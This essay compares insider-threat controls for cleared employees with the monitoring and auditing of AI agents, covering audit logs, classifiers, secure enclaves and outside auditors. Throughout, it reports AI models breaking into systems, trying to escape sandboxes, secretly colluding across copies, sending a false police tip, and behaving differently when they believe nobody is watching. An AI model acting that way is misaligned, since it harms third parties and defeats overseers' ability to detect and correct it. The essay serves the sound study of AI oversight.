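Instructions are also a weak restraint in both cases. Teixeira continued after his supervisors told him to stop. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action. The causes surely differ, but managers should not treat a warning as a control.

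The differences between human insiders and models are at least as important. A person can carry a disc out of the building, while a model can only use the connections and tools it has, which people can list and cut. Prison sentences may deter some employees, but there is no reason to think that they deter a model.

**Copies and parallel work.** Insiders usually act alone, and one bad employee is weak evidence about the rest, but copies of a model share their flaws. The copies may also help each other. Osmonbekov reports that before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models exchanged help on an internal message board without the company's knowledge. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that separately contained agents could pass something on through email or shared documents, which is how a computer worm spreads. In multilevel security terms, any storage that two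 compartments can both read and write is a channel between them. Claude's incidents each involved a single copy, so they don't show how a group would behave.

**Repeated testing.** Anthropic put Claude back in the same situation many times with one fact changed, which no investigator can do with Snowden. It also built imitation exercises for eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a copy of the faulty exercise, and the share in which it tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary coding work.

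| Model | Severely harmful action | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 is the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 higher. The two tests rank the models quite differently. Mythos 5.1, for example, never tried to leave the sandbox but did serious harm in a third of the exercises. A clearance rates a person on a single scale of trust, and these results give little support for rating models the same way.

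The rates are also hard to apply to real work, because an automatic auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and every model that did serious harm had correctly written that its surroundings were in some way fake. Nobody yet knows how often such conditions arise in practice. Still, unlike an office that vets employees, a developer can repeat the test after each change to the model.

**Switching off.** Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Dismissing and prosecuting a person takes far longer. But developers have to notice what a model is doing before they can stop it, and each of these runs had lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work without anybody stepping in. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that the companies had not been monitoring in real time and that she was taken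 aback by how long they took to notice. Developers also can't switch off a model running on stolen weights, because the thief controls the machine.

### Failures that nobody reported

Every case here became public because someone detected it. Manning confided in an acquaintance who informed the authorities, Snowden identified himself, and Teixeira's files spread across the internet until reporters found them. A spy who sells a few documents a year to one buyer would leave much less to find. ESET can count air-gap malware only after a researcher has obtained a copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes operations that the company disrupted, and so leaves out those it missed.

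Case reports also leave out the attempts that a defence stopped, which matters just as much for judging it. Nobody publishes a list of employees whom a compartment kept from a file they wanted, or of infected drives that a guard at the door turned away. A reader who sees only the failures cannot tell a rule that stops 99 attempts in 100 from one that stops none. The insider cases therefore show that clearances can fail, but not that agencies would be better off without them.

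Anthropic's search comes closest to an exception because it started with records rather than a complaint. The two victims the company had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, so these incidents might have stayed unknown without the search. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate, since in most of those runs the model probably had no open connection and no reason to attack anything. The first scan would also have missed any run whose transcript showed no sign of internet access.

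## Auditing in practice: logs, outside examiners and two sets of secrets

Anthropic could search for old break-ins because it had kept its test transcripts. Someone still has to read such records soon enough to act on them, and AI companies and the operators of classified networks have both struggled to do this. Outside examiners face a further difficulty because they and the developer may lack permission to see each other's secrets.

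### What the Orange Book required in a log

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) explains the audit duties for each Orange Book class. Each class includes the duties of the class below it.

| Class | What the system must be able to record |
|---|---|
| C2 | Logins, opening and deleting files, printing, and what operators and administrators do, with the time, the user and whether the action succeeded |
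| B1 | The security level of each file, changes to the level of a device or connection, and any removal of labels from printed pages |
| B2 | Events that could operate a covert storage channel |
| B3 | Events that suggest an imminent violation, with an immediate alert to the security administrator and automatic action if they continue |
| A1 | Nothing further |

Administrators could choose which of these events to record. Choosing in advance keeps the machine fast, but nobody can reliably predict which events will matter later. Recording everything and searching it afterwards avoids that problem but produces a very large log.

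The guide requires auditing of any covert storage channel faster than 10 bits per second and recommends the ability to audit much slower ones. It also recommends reading the log at least once a week, but notes that a week may be too long. A channel just under 10 bits per second could send about 6 million bits between weekly reviews, or roughly 250 pages of text. The alert at B3 shortens the delay, but only for events defined in advance.

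The guide gives the log the same classification as the most secret data on the machine, so anyone who reads it needs the highest clearance. It also advises making the auditor and the administrator different people, because one person with both jobs could switch off the log, tamper with files and switch the log on again. The later guide, by Gligor, omits covert channels that only administrators can use, because administrators have easier ways to disclose secrets.

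### Logs on classified networks

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's case database for his own name and address to find out whether anyone suspected him. The database recorded these searches, but after his arrest in 2001, a commission led by William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, found that the bureau rarely looked at such records. Even an investigator with little training would have been suspicious of an agent who repeatedly searched for himself.

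The CIA had fewer logs to examine after someone copied a large collection of hacking tools from one of its development networks in 2016. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the tools in March 2017. The CIA's own task force reported that the network had no monitoring of users' activity and no robust audit of its servers. It added that if a foreign state had taken the tools without publishing them, the agency might still not have known. A jury convicted a former CIA engineer, Joshua Schulte, in 2022.

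### What AI companies record, and how fast they read it

A transcript of an AI agent's work usually contains more than an Orange Book log. It includes the agent's instructions, its tool calls, their results and often its written reasoning. Anthropic had the relevant transcripts for all four of the break-ins it disclosed in 2026, but finding them took a long time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the fourth break-in happened in January and was discovered in August.

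No routine review found any of the four. The last turned up before METR's outside examination began, and only because METR was due to see the transcripts.

Anthropic's wider scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them, so Anthropic used Claude. This is fast, but copies of a model share blind spots, so it departs from the old advice to separate the auditor from the people under audit. An examiner could measure the problem by planting known violations among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewing model finds.

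The 1987 guide also predicted that people would behave better if they knew about the log. A model told about the log may change what it writes as well as what it does. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when told that operators would not read its answers. A record of the commands an agent ran and the data it sent out is harder to distort than its reasoning, provided the agent cannot alter the log.

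### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

*Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic published its report on this kind of behaviour on October 9. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and briefed the White House.

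Faster review would have needed a separate log entry for each piece of data an agent sent outside, giving the destination, the task and the result, which are scattered through a long text in a transcript. It would also have needed a rule that flagged the entry without judging whether the tip was true, since a program cannot easily recognise a false murder tip. The rule could instead check whether a test had sent a form to a website missing from its approved list, which a program can easily detect.

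The rule has to be narrow. Anthropic's first scan looked for any sign of internet access and flagged about 1.9% of transcripts. At that rate, a company running a million agent tasks a day would get 19,000 alerts a day, and staff would soon stop reading them. A rule that flags only forms sent to unapproved sites would produce far fewer alerts in a test environment. But it would work badly for agents that serve the public, because customers want them to fill in forms on sites that nobody has approved.

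Someone also has to be on duty, with the authority to stop the agent and a number to call at the police department. With all this in place, Anthropic could have told the police the same day. That would matter more if the tip looked genuine and named a real person. But the agent would still have sent the tip, because submitting a form takes a second and the alert comes afterwards. Preventing that requires either a check before submission, like the label checks on tool calls, or no internet connection.

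Official reporting rules do little about slow detection. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so a company that reads its logs slowly can report later. A false tip marked as spam would almost certainly fall below the law's reporting threshold. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California applies the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

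The federal government has also pressed companies to report incidents, though they can report only those they notice. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the first action of the administration's AI task force to another Anthropic incident, in which a model under test submitted visa applications. The task force then told AI companies to report such behaviour, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

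### Nuclear secrets on one side, a company's model on the other

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, knows which questions about weapons are dangerous, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has the model and its customers' conversations, and has its own reasons to protect them. Neither side's label dominates the other's, so under the Bell-LaPadula rules neither may simply hand over what it has.

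Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in 2024. Anthropic put a version of Claude into a Top Secret cloud environment, where NNSA staff could question it without revealing their questions to the company. The label rules allow a model to move up to a higher classification in this way. To bring the results back down, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and released it in a controlled but unclassified form that Anthropic's engineers could use. Having people who understand the secrets declassify the results is slow, but it avoids trusting a program to do it.

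| Material | NNSA | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified weapons knowledge | Held it | Did not receive it |
| Claude in the Top Secret environment | Could question it | Supplied it |
| List of indicators | Wrote and released it | Received it |
| Customers' conversations | Did not receive them | Held them |

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless. Customer privacy ruled out sharing real conversations with the NNSA, so the tests used a few hundred artificial ones. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had been right 96% of the time, catching 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raising no false alarms.

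The second result is weaker than it looks, because the two percentages together imply that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. If there were 300 prompts in all, about 75 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have nearly an even chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations when nuclear issues in the Middle East were in the news. A second stage, which looked at related conversations together, then cleared them.

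Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected in *Wired* that a model never trained on secret nuclear material has little to reveal, so its failure to reveal anything does not prove that the NNSA's questions were thorough. The objection applies more to the tests of Claude than to the classifier, which only has to recognise a subject. But outsiders cannot check the classifier either, because the list and the test prompts are not public, and publishing them would help people evade it. Users can already learn a little about the list from every refusal, so the classifier is a slow channel from the NNSA's knowledge to the public.

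### Tests inside secure hardware

The NNSA project worked because the agency could host the model and was willing to release a list. Secure hardware might let two parties run a test without either of them giving up anything. An *enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can also produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running inside, called an *attestation*. A test would work as follows:

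1. The developer and the examiner agree on a testing program and inspect its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and both sides check the attestation.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the examiner sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

If the result is a score out of 1,000, it can take 1,001 values and so carries at most about 10 bits, far too few to reveal the weights or the questions. Like the cap on data leaving a weight enclave, this limit holds whatever the model does, provided the program releases only the score and Low can observe nothing else.

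OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried the idea in a pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of the secret one and public biology questions in place of the secret test. The pilot showed that the steps could work together on an AI chip. No valuable secret was at risk, so nobody had much reason to attack it.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge built a second prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), and used it to run standard benchmarks on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The prototype also let outsiders verify that a published score came from a particular model and test. Its enclaves had no access to AI chips, so the model ran on ordinary processors, which would be too slow for testing a very large model.

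Both prototypes depend on the hardware being as secure as its makers claim. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed how to extract keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the host of a test always has, though an outside thief rarely does. The two sides could keep the machine in a neutral place under joint guard, but an accrediting official would still have to approve it before it could hold classified questions.

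A fixed test also leaves out much of what examiners do. They read an answer, become suspicious and ask something else. If they see every answer, far more than 10 bits leaves the enclave, and the developer may object. The test is no longer secret if the developer sees the questions. Enclaves therefore suit the routine part of an examination, such as repeating a secret benchmark on each new model. A checksum can show that the tested weights are the ones a company later uses, and replaying a sample of answers could help confirm that its servers are running them.

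### The auditors due by the end of December

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

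The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced some after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

An auditor hired in December may have no settled standards to check for a month, because the companies have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model requires much more access than assessing whether a company's controls work.

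Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with examinations of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such examinations and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points unspecified.

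In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes the most access so far, reporting that a team from METR has begun to receive "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It prefers this to publishing everything because some information could help attackers or competitors. In effect, it is admitting a few outsiders to a compartment and letting them publish their conclusions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight.

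More than 100 researchers and other specialists had proposed conditions for such arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under the proposal, evaluators should control what they publish, take no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture seems to fail the last condition, because it and Anthropic announced a large partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. METR, a nonprofit, has fewer such ties.

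### Auditors and accreditors compared

| | Official who accredits a classified system | Auditor hired under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Works for the government, often for the agency that wants the system | Chosen by the company under examination |
| Access | Set by official rules | Negotiated with the company |
| Power to refuse | Can keep the system from handling secret data | None under the accord |

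Accreditors are not fully independent, because their own agency may need the system urgently, but the manufacturer does not choose them. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that followed the Orange Book, let manufacturers choose and pay the testing laboratory, which made the laboratory's position more like an auditor's. Ross Anderson criticised this because a manufacturer could look for the most lenient laboratory. AI companies could do the same with auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

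Hired examiners may sometimes have better access than government officials. The public account of how the Pentagon tested Claude describes realistic prompts and comparisons with baselines. A METR team with the access of an Anthropic employee could learn more about how a model was made than the officials who approved it for secret data. Whether that leads to better judgements depends on the methods, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the ways of evaluating them.

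The clearest difference is that a dissatisfied accreditor can withhold the authority to operate, which keeps the system off the network. Under the accord, an auditor's objections go to a committee of the company's own board. An auditor with the right to publish can embarrass the company, and customers or insurers might insist on a favourable report before they sign a contract. Without such pressure, a company can release a model over its auditor's objections and still comply with the accord.
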